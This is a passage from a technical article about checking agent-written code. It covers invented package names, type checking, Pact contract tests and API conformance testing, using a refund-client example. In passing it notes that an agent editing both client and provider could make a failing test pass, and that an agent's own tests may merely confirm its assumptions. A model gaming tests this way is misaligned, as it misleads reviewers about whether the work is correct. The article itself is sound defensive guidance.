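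Raj and Sahu report a much larger share of registered names. They gave two Llama models 300 Python requests, 105 of them designed to provoke made-up packages, and checked each package name with a PyPI lookup and then a classifier. Half of the 179 flags were for packages that weren't on PyPI, and the other half were for packages that existed but had registry entries the classifier marked as suspicious. They conclude that a lookup alone would miss half of the hallucinations.

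That is probably too high. Of the 90 flags for packages that exist, 36 were for `pil` and 10 for `faiss`. `PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow, and `faiss` is the correct one for `faiss-cpu`. Names of this kind, including `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, account for 54 of the 90. The detector collects names from import statements as well as install commands, and it uses its mapping only when PyPI has no package under the imported name. Many of these flags may therefore concern correct code. Raj and Sahu acknowledge they haven't checked every flagged package. Their result also doesn't contradict the 1%, because Churilov excluded names that already existed when the model wrote them.

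### Remedies beyond a lookup

An **allowlist** contains the packages that an organisation has approved. An attacker can't add a package to it just by registering a name, so it is the most dependable defence against oracle poisoning, provided that the reviewer does more than repeat the lookup. The drawback is that somebody has to review each new package, and a new integration often needs one that nobody in the organisation has used before.

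**Age and provenance signals** take less work to check. Hillah and colleagues flag packages that are less than 180 days old and have only one release, no named author or hardly any description. They give each rule a probability as a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of past cases. A new package without a named author starts with 3 counts for "suspect" and 7 for "harmless", which gives a probability of 3/(3 + 7), or 0.30. If a reviewer finds one such package harmless, the next one's probability drops to 3/11, about 0.27. The researchers chose the starting counts by judgement, not from measurements. In their test, the rules flagged ten answers that the lookup had passed, each involving one of two young packages. The researchers don't claim that either package is malicious, so the test doesn't show whether the rules catch real attacks.

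A **classifier** combines signals like these automatically. Raj and Sahu built one with ten features and 400 decision trees, but a rule with just two features, the number of listed maintainers and whether there is a GitHub link, did equally well. Each model's test set had only 2 to 12 invented names, so neither result is very firm. An attacker could also add a GitHub link.

**Pinning** means recording the exact version of each package, usually with a hash of its contents, so that every later install fetches the same files. This protects a project if a safe package later becomes malicious, but not if the first version installed came from an attacker. The agent also has to pick a sensible version. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined whether the versions models choose on their own are safe or can be installed.

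None of these checks protects against untrusted sources if the agent can install packages from anywhere. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that coding agents were much better at noticing bad names than bad sources, and installed from untrusted registries almost every time. The list of permitted registries therefore belongs in the machine's configuration, where the agent can't change it.

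It is also possible to make the model itself invent fewer packages. The training method in *LLM Ghostbusters* reduced the rate of invented packages from about 21% to 2.6% for the smaller DeepSeek model and from 28% to 6.1% for the larger one. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reduced the rate to zero without any training. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities. PackMonitor has a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI. When the model is writing a name after `pip install`, PackMonitor finds the tokens that could still lead to a name on the list and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

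In one test, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages that five small models recommended without PackMonitor did not exist. With PackMonitor, all of them existed, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. This guarantee depends on the package list, and a list copied from PyPI includes any malicious packages hosted there. The guarantee also covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not import statements, requirements files or the work of coding agents.

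There is a less obvious risk. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests installing `google-protobuf`, which doesn't exist. The real package is called `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, PackMonitor can only steer it towards some other name that begins that way. The result is a package that exists but isn't the one the program needs, and the install no longer fails. The paper counts how many recommended packages exist, not how many are the right ones. It does show that scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, stay the same, but those problems hardly ever require installing anything.

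| Remedy | Name nobody has registered | Attacker's package under an invented name | Genuine package, wrong purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Allowlist | Catches it | Catches it, if reviewers are careful | Misses it if approved |
| Age signals, classifiers | Need a lookup first | May catch it while it is new | Usually miss it |
| Pinned version and hash | Fails at the first install | Stops later changes only | Misses it |
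| PackMonitor | Prevents it in `pip install` commands | Misses it if listed | Misses it, and may cause it |

### Functions and arguments in real packages

Once the right package is installed, the next check is whether it contains what the code uses. In Java or Go, the compiler does this. In Python, a script can import the package and compare each call with the function's signature. A type checker, such as Mypy or Pyright, does something similar without running the code. It works out what kind of object each variable holds, finds the function in the package's type annotations, and checks the names and types of the call's arguments against them.

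Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested both type checkers on code from six models, most of them now old (GPT-4 and Claude 3 were among the best). Depending on the model and the set of problems, 8% to 40% of answers used library features that don't exist. The tools they tested detected between 14% and 85% of these. After reviewing 600 failures by hand, the researchers estimated that even an ideal tool of this kind could catch only 48.5% to 77%. The 85% exceeds that limit because the tools sometimes flagged a program that used a nonexistent feature, but for the wrong reason.

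In one case that the type checkers missed, a model passed a list of pairs to NumPy's `random.choice`, which requires a one-dimensional array. The call fails when it runs, but the annotations don't specify the number of dimensions, so the type checkers couldn't detect the error. In other missed cases, the type of a value depended on the data. The tools did best on missing packages and failed imports, which are also the easiest errors to catch by running the import. They also raise false alarms. When Pyright flagged a GPT-4 program in the BigCodeBench collection, the program failed only about a third of the time.

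More recent work suggests that out-of-date knowledge is a bigger problem than pure invention, at least for packages that change quickly. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 files that models had written for LangChain, AutoGen and similar frameworks for building AI applications. They found import errors in 84 of them. These are the counts by type:

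| Error | Instances |
|---|---|
| Real function or class, wrong location in the package | 93 |
| Import statement missing | 79 |
| Invented package, module or class | 28 |
| Outdated interface | 17 |
| Import never used | 11 |

In one example, GPT-5.2 imported a PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, although LangChain had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. This code passes a registry lookup because LangChain exists, but importing the file with the current version installed fails immediately. The researchers chose these frameworks because they change often, so the 84% shouldn't be applied to stable libraries. Giving the models current documentation and feedback from a validator reduced library errors by 38% to 55%.

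Telling the model which version to write for doesn't seem to help much. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on several major versions of widely used Python libraries and found no measurable improvement from stating the version. Some of the wrong calls would have been correct in a different version. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), models that had correctly switched to an updated function still often produced code that failed. Wrong parameters were the most common update-related cause, at 26.6%. Pinning the version is still useful because it gives the compiler or type checker one definite version to compare the code with.

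An existence check will pass outdated calls that still work. Maintainers often deprecate a function before removing it, which means they advise against using it while it still works. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored models on tasks that either a current or a deprecated function could solve. When updating old code, the best method succeeded on 80% of tasks if either function counted, but on only 50% if the function had to be current. The gap comes from code that works now but may break at the next upgrade. Many packages emit a warning when a program calls a deprecated function, so tests that treat these warnings as errors would catch some of these calls.

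For the refund client, these checks expose only version A, because versions B to E call real functions with valid arguments. If the provider published its own typed Python package, with a function such as `refund(payment: str, amount: int)`, a type checker would reject version B, because the function has no argument called `amount_cents`. It would still accept version C, because 20 and 2000 are both integers. It could catch version D only if the package listed the possible statuses as a type and the project required the code to handle each of them. It would accept version E, because fetching one page of refunds is a valid call.

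## Contract tests between a client and a provider

A contract test checks a client and a provider separately against the same examples. The client's team writes down the requests its client sends and the responses it expects. The provider's team then sends those requests to its own service and compares the real responses with the expected ones. This can expose an endpoint or field that an agent invented when writing the client, because the agent didn't write the service.

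### Consumer-driven contracts

The idea comes from service-oriented business software, where clients are usually called "consumers". *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product search service with two clients, a marketing application and a reseller's website. Each search result shows whether the product is in stock, which the service finds out through a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system. Neither client uses the stock field, but the provider can't remove it because both clients check each response against the full schema and would reject one without it. Robinson proposes that each client specify only the parts of the response it needs and give these expectations to the provider as tests. The provider can then remove the stock field, and a test will fail if it removes something a client needs, such as the price.

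Martin Fowler's article *Contract Test* (2011) points out that a team testing against a mock can't tell whether the mock still resembles the real service. Fowler recommends a separate set of tests that make the same calls to the real service and check that the mock's answers agree with it, at least in format. How often to run them should depend on how often the service changes, not the client, so once a day is often enough. If one fails, somebody has to update the mock and probably the client too.

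Robinson was mainly concerned with providers that break working clients. An agent-built client may never have worked, so Fowler's question about the mock is more relevant here. Current tools address both concerns.

### What the client's half of a Pact test establishes

Pact is a widely used open-source tool for this kind of testing. Pact's *Introduction* calls its approach "contract by example", because each test covers one concrete request and response, whereas a schema describes everything an interface allows. For version B of the refund client, which sends `amount_cents` instead of `amount`, the client's half works like this:

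1. The agent's test gives Pact the expected request and the response to return. Pact starts a mock server on the developer's machine.
2. The client sends a real HTTP request to the mock server.
3. The mock server compares this request with the expected one. If they match, it returns the prepared response.
4. The test checks that the client handled the response correctly.
5. Pact writes the example to a contract file.

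The file looks roughly like this (without headers):

```json
{
  "consumer": {"name": "shop"},
  "provider": {"name": "refund-service"},
  "interactions": [{
    "description": "a partial refund of 20 dollars",
    "providerState": "payment pay_81 of 100 dollars exists",
    "request": {
      "method": "POST",
      "path": "/v1/refunds",
      "body": {"payment": "pay_81", "amount_cents": 2000}
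    },
    "response": {
      "status": 200,
      "body": {"status": "succeeded"}
    }
  }]
}
```

This test is somewhat stricter than the unit test in the first section because the client has to produce an actual HTTP message. Version A can't pass it, because Pact checks afterwards that the expected request arrived at the mock server, and no request gets there if the test mocks the missing package.

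Version B passes because the agent put `amount_cents` in both the client and the expected request. The test would also pass if the agent invented the endpoint `/v1/payments/pay_81/refund` and used it in both places, because the mock server would answer at that address. According to Pact's own explanation, the client's test starts by "assuming the provider returns the expected response for this request". Until the request is replayed against the provider, the contract records only the agent's assumptions about the service, and a passing test shows only that the client is consistent with them.

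Pact's *FAQ* warns developers not to generate the contract file from a schema, because nothing would then connect the file to the client's code. It compares doing so to "marking your own exam". A similar problem arises when an agent writes both the client and the expectations, because nothing yet connects the file to the provider.

### How the provider replays the contract

In provider verification, Pact sends each request in the file to a running copy of the provider and compares the real response with the expected one. The provider's team usually runs this in its own build. The external evidence comes from this step. A request to an invented endpoint gets a 404, and verification fails. It also fails if the client relies on a response field that the service doesn't return.

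The replayed request can succeed only if payment `pay_81` exists. Pact's *Provider states* explains that the contract names this precondition, here "payment pay_81 of 100 dollars exists", and the provider's team writes a little code to insert the payment directly into the database before the replay. A provider state can also force a response that is hard to provoke, such as a server error. Pact replays every example in isolation, so none depends on what an earlier one left behind. Writing the set-up code also requires someone who knows the service to read the name of each state. If an agent invents a state such as "refund awaiting approval" for a service that has no approvals, the provider's developers will probably ask what it means.

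Matching rules determine how closely the real values have to agree with the example. Without a rule, Pact requires the exact value. Pact's *Matching* describes three looser options:

- A type rule accepts any value of the same type, so `2000` would match any integer.
- A regular expression accepts any text that fits a pattern, such as a date format.
- An "each like" rule accepts a list of any length with at least one element, provided that every element has the right structure.

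Pact recommends matching requests exactly, because the client controls what it sends, and matching responses loosely, so that a harmless change in the data doesn't make a test fail. According to Pact's *Gotchas*, the mock server rejects a request whose body contains a field the contract doesn't list, but verification ignores extra fields in the provider's response. The client presumably ignores them too, and another client may need them.

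### Brokers and deployment gates

The client's team and the provider's team usually work in different repositories, so they need somewhere to exchange contracts and results. The Pact Broker is a server that stores each contract with the version of the client that produced it, and each verdict with the version of the provider that was running. Pact's *Can I Deploy* gives this example of the resulting table:

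| Client version | Provider version | Verification passed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 56 | Yes |
| 23 | 56 | Yes |
| 23 | 57 | No |
| 23 | 58 | Yes |
| 24 | 58 | Yes |
| 25 | 58 | No |

Before a release, the deployment script runs `can-i-deploy`, which looks up the provider version now in production and checks that the client has been successfully verified against it. For example, if production runs provider version 56, the script can release client version 23, which passed against 56, but not client version 24, which passed against 58 but not 56. If the check fails, the command's exit code stops the script, so an agent that can edit the client but not the deployment pipeline can't bypass the check.

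When a client's expectation is wrong, the failure appears in the provider's build, which can annoy a team that has done nothing wrong. Pact's "pending pacts" feature addresses this by treating a new contract as pending until a branch of the provider has successfully verified it once. While the contract is pending, a failure doesn't break the provider's build, but the broker still records it and the client stays blocked. If verification fails after that first success, the provider must have changed, so the build breaks.

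A new contract can fail because it contains an invention or a reasonable request for a feature that the provider hasn't built yet. Consumer-driven development encourages such requests, and the software can't distinguish them from inventions. If the same agent works on both repositories, it could make the test pass by adding `amount_cents` to the provider, so a person should decide which side is wrong.

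### The refund clients under verification

With the contract shown above, version B also passes verification. Pact replays the request with `amount_cents`. The service ignores the unknown field, refunds the full $100, and replies:

```json
{"id": "ref_5", "amount": 10000, "status": "succeeded"}
```

The contract requires a status code of 200 and the word "succeeded", and the response has both. The `amount` of 10000 reveals the fault, but the contract doesn't include that field, so Pact ignores it. `can-i-deploy` would then allow the release.

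Pact's *Writing Consumer tests* warns about almost exactly this case, which it calls "Garbage In, Garbage Out". In its example, a client sends `lastname` to a service whose optional field is called `surname`, and the service discards the value and returns 200. It recommends expecting the new values in the response. If the agent's contract also requires `"amount": 2000` in the response, verification fails because the real response contains 10000. Verification also fails if the agent repeats its naming mistake and expects `amount_cents`, because the service returns no such field. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the right name to expose the fault, as long as the contract requires the refunded amount in the response.

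The rule for that amount has to be exact, though. A type rule accepts both 10000 and 2000, so version B passes again if the agent guessed the response field's name correctly. Pact does say to choose between exact and loose matching for each field, but a developer or an agent who follows only the general advice on responses will turn off the one comparison that matters here.

Some services don't return the updated values. For these, Pact suggests using the same test data for the body of the POST request and for the expected response to a later GET. The expected list of refunds would then contain `amount_cents`, which the real list doesn't, so verification would fail. This only works if the service uses the same field names in both directions. Replaying the POST request can't detect a wrong field name if the service queues every request without checking the body, since the reply is the same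 whatever the client sends.

**Version C** sends `"amount": 20` because the agent treats the unit as dollars. The service refunds 20 cents and returns 20, which is the value the agent expects, so even exact matching passes. The Code Whisperer's *getting started with contract tests* criticizes Pact for checking only the shape of a contract and not its meaning. This is a little too harsh, since matching an exact amount catches version B, but it is fair for version C.

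A provider state could reveal that the client uses the wrong unit. Suppose the service refuses to refund more than what is left of a payment. The contract describes a payment of 100 dollars, of which 90 dollars have been refunded, and requires the service to reject a further refund of 20 dollars. The provider's developers know that the service uses cents, so they set up a payment of 10,000 cents with 9,000 refunded. Version C then requests 20, the service refunds 20 cents, and verification fails because the contract expected an error. An agent that assumes amounts are in dollars is unlikely to write such an example to check the unit, but it might write one while testing error handling.

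Type rules on requests can also hide a mismatch. Suppose someone who knows the unit writes the expected request, with 2000 as the amount and a type rule on that amount. Version C sends 20, which the mock server accepts because it is an integer. During verification, Pact replays the example value from the contract, 2000, and the provider handles it correctly. Both halves of the test pass, although the client never sends the request that Pact replayed. With exact matching, the client's half would have failed.

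Version D treats "pending" as a finished refund. Its contract has one example, a successful refund, and the service can produce that response, so verification passes. A type rule on the status would also accept "pending" during verification, but it wouldn't test how the client handles it. Catching the fault requires a second example with a provider state such as "the shop's balance is too low", a response of "pending", and an assertion that the client keeps the case open. Version D fails the client's half of this test. Verification confirms that the service returns "pending" in that state.

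A regular expression in the contract could allow both "succeeded" and "pending", but verification would then test only the status the provider happened to return. Pact deliberately doesn't let a contract specify that a field may be missing or null. According to its FAQ, verification would otherwise pass even if the provider's test data never contained a value for the field. Developers who want to cover several variants have to write an example for each.

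A successful response also doesn't guarantee the intended outcome. Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* states that contract tests don't check side effects, so a "succeeded" response to a payment request shows only what the provider reports, not where the money went. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents to copy a file to another site in a live data storage service, then polled that site every three seconds. In 23 of 56 runs with no injected fault, the complete file had not arrived by the 30-second deadline. Some of the agents had supplied a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but didn't copy the file. These agents called the service directly instead of writing a client for it, but a contract test that checked only whether the call was accepted would have missed both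 the wrong identifiers and the missed deadlines.

**Version E** reads only the first page of earlier refunds. Its contract probably has a provider state with one earlier refund and an "each like" rule for the list, and it passes verification. Verification ignores the `has_more` flag because it is an extra field. An example that exposes the fault would need at least eleven refunds, with the one for this payment on the second page, and a test that the client fetches that page before it sends any money.

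An agent that knew enough to write the correct example for fault D or E would probably have written the client correctly too. Contract tests are more likely to catch these faults if someone else writes the examples from the service's documentation.

### Why Pact doesn't suit public APIs

Real refund services mostly belong to outside companies, and Pact's documentation advises against using the tool for public APIs, partly for organisational reasons. The provider's team has to run the verification, and a payment company with many thousands of customers won't do this for each of them. The provider also can't discuss a proposed change with clients it can't identify. Robinson's article already limited the pattern to a single enterprise or a closed community of services. GOV.UK's developer documentation, *Pact Testing*, describes a typical use, between the organisation's own APIs and the applications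 that depend on them.

A customer also can't insert a payment into the payment company's database, so the only way to prepare a provider state is to use the API under test. Before replaying the $20 refund, the shop's test would have to create a $100 payment through the API. According to Pact, this makes tests slower and more brittle, and clearing away old data can take many further calls. Some states may be impossible to set up. The shop can test the "pending" example only if the company offers a way to keep a test refund pending.

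A team can still replay its own contract against a vendor's test environment, and Pact's documentation doesn't rule this out. But the payment will have a new identifier each time, so the team has to replace `pay_81` in the request. It also has to insert a valid secret key, because one saved in the contract may have expired. Pact's FAQ cautions that any such change to the request makes it easier to miss a real fault. For example, if the verifier always supplies a correct `Authorization` header, the test won't catch a client that builds the header wrongly.

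Fowler's older kind of contract test is often the better fit for an outside vendor. The client's team runs its own calls against a test instance of the service on a schedule and compares the results with its mocks. The vendor only has to provide a test account. Running only the client's half of Pact is the worst choice, because the resulting contract file looks like an agreement even though the vendor has never seen it.

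### Comparing the contract with a schema

Bi-directional contract testing is another way to avoid the problem. It is a feature of PactFlow, a commercial version of the Pact Broker that the software company SmartBear sells. According to PactFlow's *Bi-Directional Contract Testing Guide*, the provider uploads an OpenAPI document, and the client's team uploads a contract file that its tests generate with Pact or another mocking tool. PactFlow then compares the files field by field, without replaying the requests, to check that the client uses only what the provider's schema offers. For an outside API, the client's team can regularly download the vendor's published schema and use it as the provider's document.

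The comparison catches an invented endpoint because the schema doesn't list it. It catches the `amount_cents` in version B's request only if the schema forbids unlisted fields. The requirement that exposed version B in the replay no longer helps if the agent has guessed the response field correctly, because the contract expects an `amount` of 2000 and the schema defines `amount` as an integer. The comparison doesn't send the request, so the 10000 never appears. Version C passes because 20 is also an integer. D and E pass because "succeeded" is an allowed status and a single page is an allowed response.

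PactFlow acknowledges that the guarantees are weaker than with replay. The advantage is that the two teams don't have to coordinate provider states or releases. PactFlow's comparison of methods gives end-to-end tests a plus for checking the meaning of data and both kinds of contract testing a minus.

Comparing a client against a schema also requires the client's team to trust that the schema describes the provider's behaviour accurately, whereas a replay tests that behaviour directly. PactFlow's procedure therefore has the provider test its service against the schema before uploading the schema. A team that downloads a vendor's schema can't see whether the vendor ran this test. If the schema is out of date, the comparison can reject a working client or pass a faulty one.

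### Agents and contract tests in 2026

Coding agents can now write contract tests with purpose-built tools. SmartBear's MCP server connects AI assistants to PactFlow through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI models access to tools. Pact's *SmartBear MCP Server* lists a function that generates a complete, runnable Pact test. SmartBear's *Test Generation featuring AI* says the generator can work from source code, an OpenAPI description or captured traffic.

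The contract's accuracy depends on what the generator reads. If it reads version B's source code, it will most likely put `amount_cents` in the contract, and the mistake will then show up only when the contract is checked against the provider. An OpenAPI description would give it the right name, `amount`. According to SmartBear's instructions, though, a test generated from OpenAPI alone calls a placeholder client, which the developer has to replace, because the generator hasn't seen the real one. Until then the test runs none of the agent's code, so it would pass with any of the five versions of the refund client. Once the real client is in place, version B fails in the client's half of the test, because it sends `amount_cents` and the mock server expects `amount`.

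SmartBear has also used these tools on the MCP server itself, which is a client of the PactFlow API. *Practice what you Pact* (Vaz, 2026) describes tests for more than 40 endpoints, partly generated by an AI assistant using a "skill", a set of instructions for writing Pact tests. Every push to the main branch runs the tests and publishes the contracts. `can-i-deploy` then waits up to five minutes for verification results from two providers, the main PactFlow API and a separate one for AI features. SmartBear controls the client and both providers, as Pact's documentation recommends.

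The skill recommends type rules, and it flagged several places where the first draft had used exact values. One was an environment's identifier, where the advice was sensible because any valid identifier will do. But if the test checked the `amount` in a refund response only by type, version B would pass. Vaz writes that a person still has to review the generated tests, and values like `amount` seem a good place to start.

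Vaz's article is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't report how many faults the tests caught. No published experiment seems to have measured how many faults contract tests catch in agent-written clients, with or without provider verification.

The closest controlled evidence is about independent testing in general. In a preregistered study, *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three services and compared the building agent's tests with those of a separate verifier. The verifier worked in a fresh context and designed its first tests from the specification without seeing the code. It detected significantly more of the faults than the builder's tests did (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), though it occasionally expected the wrong result. Using a model from a different company as the verifier didn't improve detection.

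This supports having someone other than the client's author write the contract, but it is weak evidence about the value of the replay. The verifier tested services, not the clients that call them. The builder's original programs were correct, and its tests missed planted faults because they were incomplete. In version B, by contrast, the agent's test covers the right request but uses the wrong field name.

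## Conformance tests for providers and protocols

Checking a client against a published schema is only useful if the provider obeys the schema. A conformance test checks this by sending requests to the provider and comparing its replies with the specification, without involving the client. *iPanda* (2025), which automates such tests for communication protocols, contrasts them with unit and integration tests because they are designed from the specification instead of the code, so it doesn't matter how the code works internally.

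### What it means to conform

A widely used formal definition comes from the computer scientist Jan Tretmans, who published it in the 1990s under the name ioco, short for "input-output conformance". It treats a service as something that receives inputs (requests) and produces outputs (replies). Let *s* be the specification, *i* the implementation, and σ any sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification describes. Write out(*i* after σ) for the set of outputs the implementation might produce next, and out(*s* after σ) for the set the specification allows. Then *i* conforms to *s* if, for every such σ,

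out(*i* after σ) ⊆ out(*s* after σ)

Silence counts as an output, so a service that never answers fails wherever the specification requires an answer.

Suppose the refund service's specification requires it to answer a valid request with "succeeded", "pending" or "failed". A service that always replies "succeeded" conforms, because that reply is allowed. A single reply of "queued" proves that a service doesn't conform, but no number of allowed replies proves that it does, since the next reply might be "queued".

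The definition only restricts what a service does after sequences that the specification describes. Version B of the refund client sends an unknown field, `amount_cents`. If the specification doesn't mention unknown fields, a service conforms whether it ignores `amount_cents` and refunds the full $100 or rejects the request. The shop loses $80 in the first case, and the client gets a harmless error in the second.

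### Generating requests from a schema

Several tools test a service automatically from its OpenAPI document. They pick an endpoint, send a request that fits the schema, and check the reply. Choosing values is the difficult part, because even a small request has far too many possible values to try them all.

*Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (Asif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution, a tool called TECTON. It breaks a request into its simplest parts, has a language model suggest a few representative values for each, and then combines them. In the paper's weather example, the low temperatures −10, 0 and 42 and the high temperatures 32, 60 and 80 give nine requests, including one in which the low is above the high. For longer requests, TECTON covers every combination of values for a few parts at a time rather than for all of them together, on the theory that most faults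 depend on only a few values. Its tests ran 70% of the code in a standard set of services, 20 percentage points more than those of earlier tools.

Many requests also need certain data to exist first, which is why Pact has provider states. TECTON puts suitable data into a test database, while other tools make the necessary calls in order. *Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (Ribeiro, Mamede and Ferreira, 2026) describes two of these other tools. RESTler infers which calls depend on which others and learns from the responses to earlier requests. EvoMaster treats test generation as a search problem and evolves tests that cover more and find more faults.

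The tools then look for some combination of these problems in the reply:

- a status code that the schema doesn't list for this endpoint
- a body that doesn't fit the schema
- a server error (a status code in the 500s)

According to Mazhar, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *OASIS*, Schemathesis and Dredd compare replies with the schema. Checking for server errors doesn't require a schema, but Ribeiro and colleagues consider it unreliable because a server error can have many causes besides a violated requirement.

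These checks would catch a refund service that returned the status "queued" if the schema listed the allowed statuses and "queued" was not among them. They would miss a service that received a correct request for 2,000 cents but refunded 10,000, because the amount in its response would still be an integer.

A bad schema also makes the tools less effective. Mazhar, Wang and Mäntylä (2026), in *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness*, introduced faults into the schemas of two test systems without changing the services, and ran EvoMaster, RESTler and Schemathesis more than 450 times. Swapping HTTP methods, such as GET for POST, did the most harm overall. Loosening the rules for requests, for example by marking required fields as optional, did harm that is easy to miss if a team checks only code coverage. On the smaller system, EvoMaster and Schemathesis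 still ran about as much of the code as before, but the shares of successes, client errors and server errors worsened by an average of 47 to 48 percentage points.

Damage to the schema's description of responses had almost no effect on the traffic the tools produced in this experiment. The study did not measure whether the tools' verdicts were right, so a wrong response schema could cause false alarms or hide real faults without changing any of the numbers.

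### How often schemas and services disagree

Estimates of how often API schemas fail to match the real API vary widely. The fault injection paper cites two older studies of schemas from APIs.guru, a public directory. In one, 40% of 91 schemas led to errors when a correct client called the real API. In the other, almost 99% of more than 1,000 schemas contained some mismatch, but that figure includes even minor ones. The community maintains the directory, so a vendor's current schema may be better than the copy there.

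Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, took the published schemas of 77 APIs and had a program generate a callable tool for each operation, using nothing but the schema. They then tried 2,190 of these tools on the live services. Calls failed for 18 of the APIs, and 524 calls (24%) failed in all. The causes overlap:

| Defect in the schema | APIs | Sampled calls |
|---|---|---|
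| Authentication missing or wrong | 8 | 416 |
| Server address incomplete | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix missing | 5 | 121 |
| Operation wrongly marked as public | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 4 |

Most failures came from single mistakes that each affected an entire API. All 151 sampled calls to Stripe and all 81 to GitHub failed, together accounting for 44% of the failures. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) reports that GitHub's schema declares no authentication because GitHub explains it in prose instead. A developer or agent that reads the ordinary documentation would get past this problem quickly, so the 24% failure rate probably overstates the trouble in practice. It also understates the trouble in another respect, because the study counted any call that completed without an error as successful, a standard that version B's request meets.

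Mastouri and colleagues also used a language model to repair the schemas from the documentation, which raised the success rate to 94%. For two APIs, the documentation didn't give a usable server address, and the model filled in `https://api.example.com`. The reference itself then contained an invented address, which would make every check that relied on the repaired schema unreliable.

The OASIS paper has the most detailed comparison. The paper treats a schema as a list of claims, for example that an endpoint exists, that a field is required or that a name may have at most 191 characters. A program called the Scorer tests each claim with requests to the running service. If a request succeeds with a field and fails without it, the field is required. The paper applies this method to 30 open-source services, 18 of which had official OpenAPI documents for comparison. A person then examined cases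 where the Scorer and the official document disagreed, without knowing the Scorer's result or the document's claim. The official document was wrong in 107 of 117 cases.

The Scorer and the documents agreed in another 6,899 cases, so they disagreed on less than 2% of the claims that both covered. Omissions were a bigger problem, as the Scorer reached 3,238 verdicts on claims that the official documents didn't address. These claims came from tool-generated schemas, so not all of them were true, but many described real behaviour. The official document for one service, CTFd, left out 79 of its 215 endpoints. A check against such a document would reject a client for calling an endpoint that exists, and the developer might then remove correct code.

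The Scorer was wrong in 49 of the 268 cases where it confirmed a parameter that the official document didn't mention. The OASIS researchers explain that it confirms a parameter if the service accepts a request containing it, even if the service ignores the parameter. It would therefore confirm that the refund service has a field called `amount_cents`. It also performed poorly on Koel, a music server that returns status 200 for some failed requests and reports the failure inside the reply. Anyone who probes a service to find out what it supports, including a coding agent, can be misled in the same two ways.

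### Rules about what a service does

A schema can specify that `amount` is an integer but not that the service should refund that amount. To express the refund requirement, the specification needs rules that relate the state of the service before a call to its state afterwards. Ribeiro (2021), in the master's thesis *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing*, traces this idea to a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. In this notation, *P*{*Q*}*R* means that if *P* is true before program *Q* runs, *R* will be true when *Q* finishes.

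GLACIER, a language that Ribeiro and colleagues propose in their paper on model checking, adds rules to an OpenAPI document about what must be true before and after a call. In their example, a service for managing tournaments, the rule for adding a player requires that a GET request for that player returns 404 (not found) before the call and 200 afterwards. The `prev` operator refers to a value from before the call. GLACIER also has invariants, which must always hold, such as a tournament never having more players than its capacity. A generator writes the basic rules by assuming that POST creates things and DELETE removes them, and developers add the rest by hand.

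A companion tool, ICEPICK, uses the rules for testing:

1. Somebody writes a simplified model of the service in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. The model tracks little more than which players, tournaments and enrolments exist.
2. A program called a model checker works out every state the model can reach.
3. ICEPICK finds paths that together visit all of these states. Each path becomes a series of API calls.
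4. It fills in random data, makes the calls and evaluates the rules before and after each one.

The number of states grows quickly as players, tournaments and enrolments are added. With one of each, the model has 6 states and ICEPICK needs 7 series of calls. With two of each, there are 193 states and 721 series. With three, there are about 46,000 states and 312,000 series, too many to run. With four, the model checker alone took more than 16 hours.

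Even the smallest model was enough to find all three faults in a broken version of the tournament service. Checking status codes alone would have missed one of them. When a client deleted an enrolment, the service gave the same HTTP response as the correct version but left the player on the tournament's list. ICEPICK found the fault by checking the list afterwards. The researchers had come across this fault in preliminary testing rather than planting it. Handwritten rules found nothing that the generated ones missed, though all three faults involved deletion, which the generated rules cover.

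Among the other services, ICEPICK found no errors in Petstore, a standard demonstration API, but couldn't test 72 of the operations in the larger run. It reported 97 errors in a third service, all because the schema didn't define the bodies of POST requests. A fourth was too irregular for the generator to produce rules. So the evidence that the method finds behavioural faults comes from three faults in one small application, which the researchers supplied themselves.

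#### A rule for the refund service

For the refund service, a natural rule is that the refunded total rises by the amount requested. Suppose that the service reports a running total for every payment, in cents. The rule would then be:

```
total after = total before + amount requested
```

The summary of GLACIER's grammar in the paper includes comparisons and logical operators but no addition, so the language might need a small extension.

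If the provider runs this as a conformance test, the test sends a correct request for 2000 cents, the total rises by 2000, and the service passes. This is the right result, because faults B and C are in the client. To say anything about them, somebody has to evaluate the rule while the agent's client makes the request, and the result depends on where "amount requested" comes from:

| Source of the amount requested | Version B (`amount_cents`) | Version C (dollars sent as cents) |
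|---|---|---|
| The field `amount` in the request | Passes: no amount means a full refund | Passes: 20 requested, 20 refunded |
| The number that the agent's test gives to the client | Fails: 2000 requested, 10,000 refunded | Passes: 20 requested, 20 refunded |
| The shop's order, $20.00, converted to cents | Fails: 2000 requested, 10,000 refunded | Fails: 2000 requested, 20 refunded |

A rule can catch version B even if the person writing it doesn't know the right field name, as with a contract test that uses an exact amount, but the amount can't come from the request. To catch version C, that person must know that the service counts in cents.

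ICEPICK would miss the fault in version E, which reads only the first page of earlier refunds. An invariant that no order gets two refunds could in principle expose it, but only when there are more than ten refunds, and ICEPICK is practical with at most two of each resource.

### Suites for shared protocols

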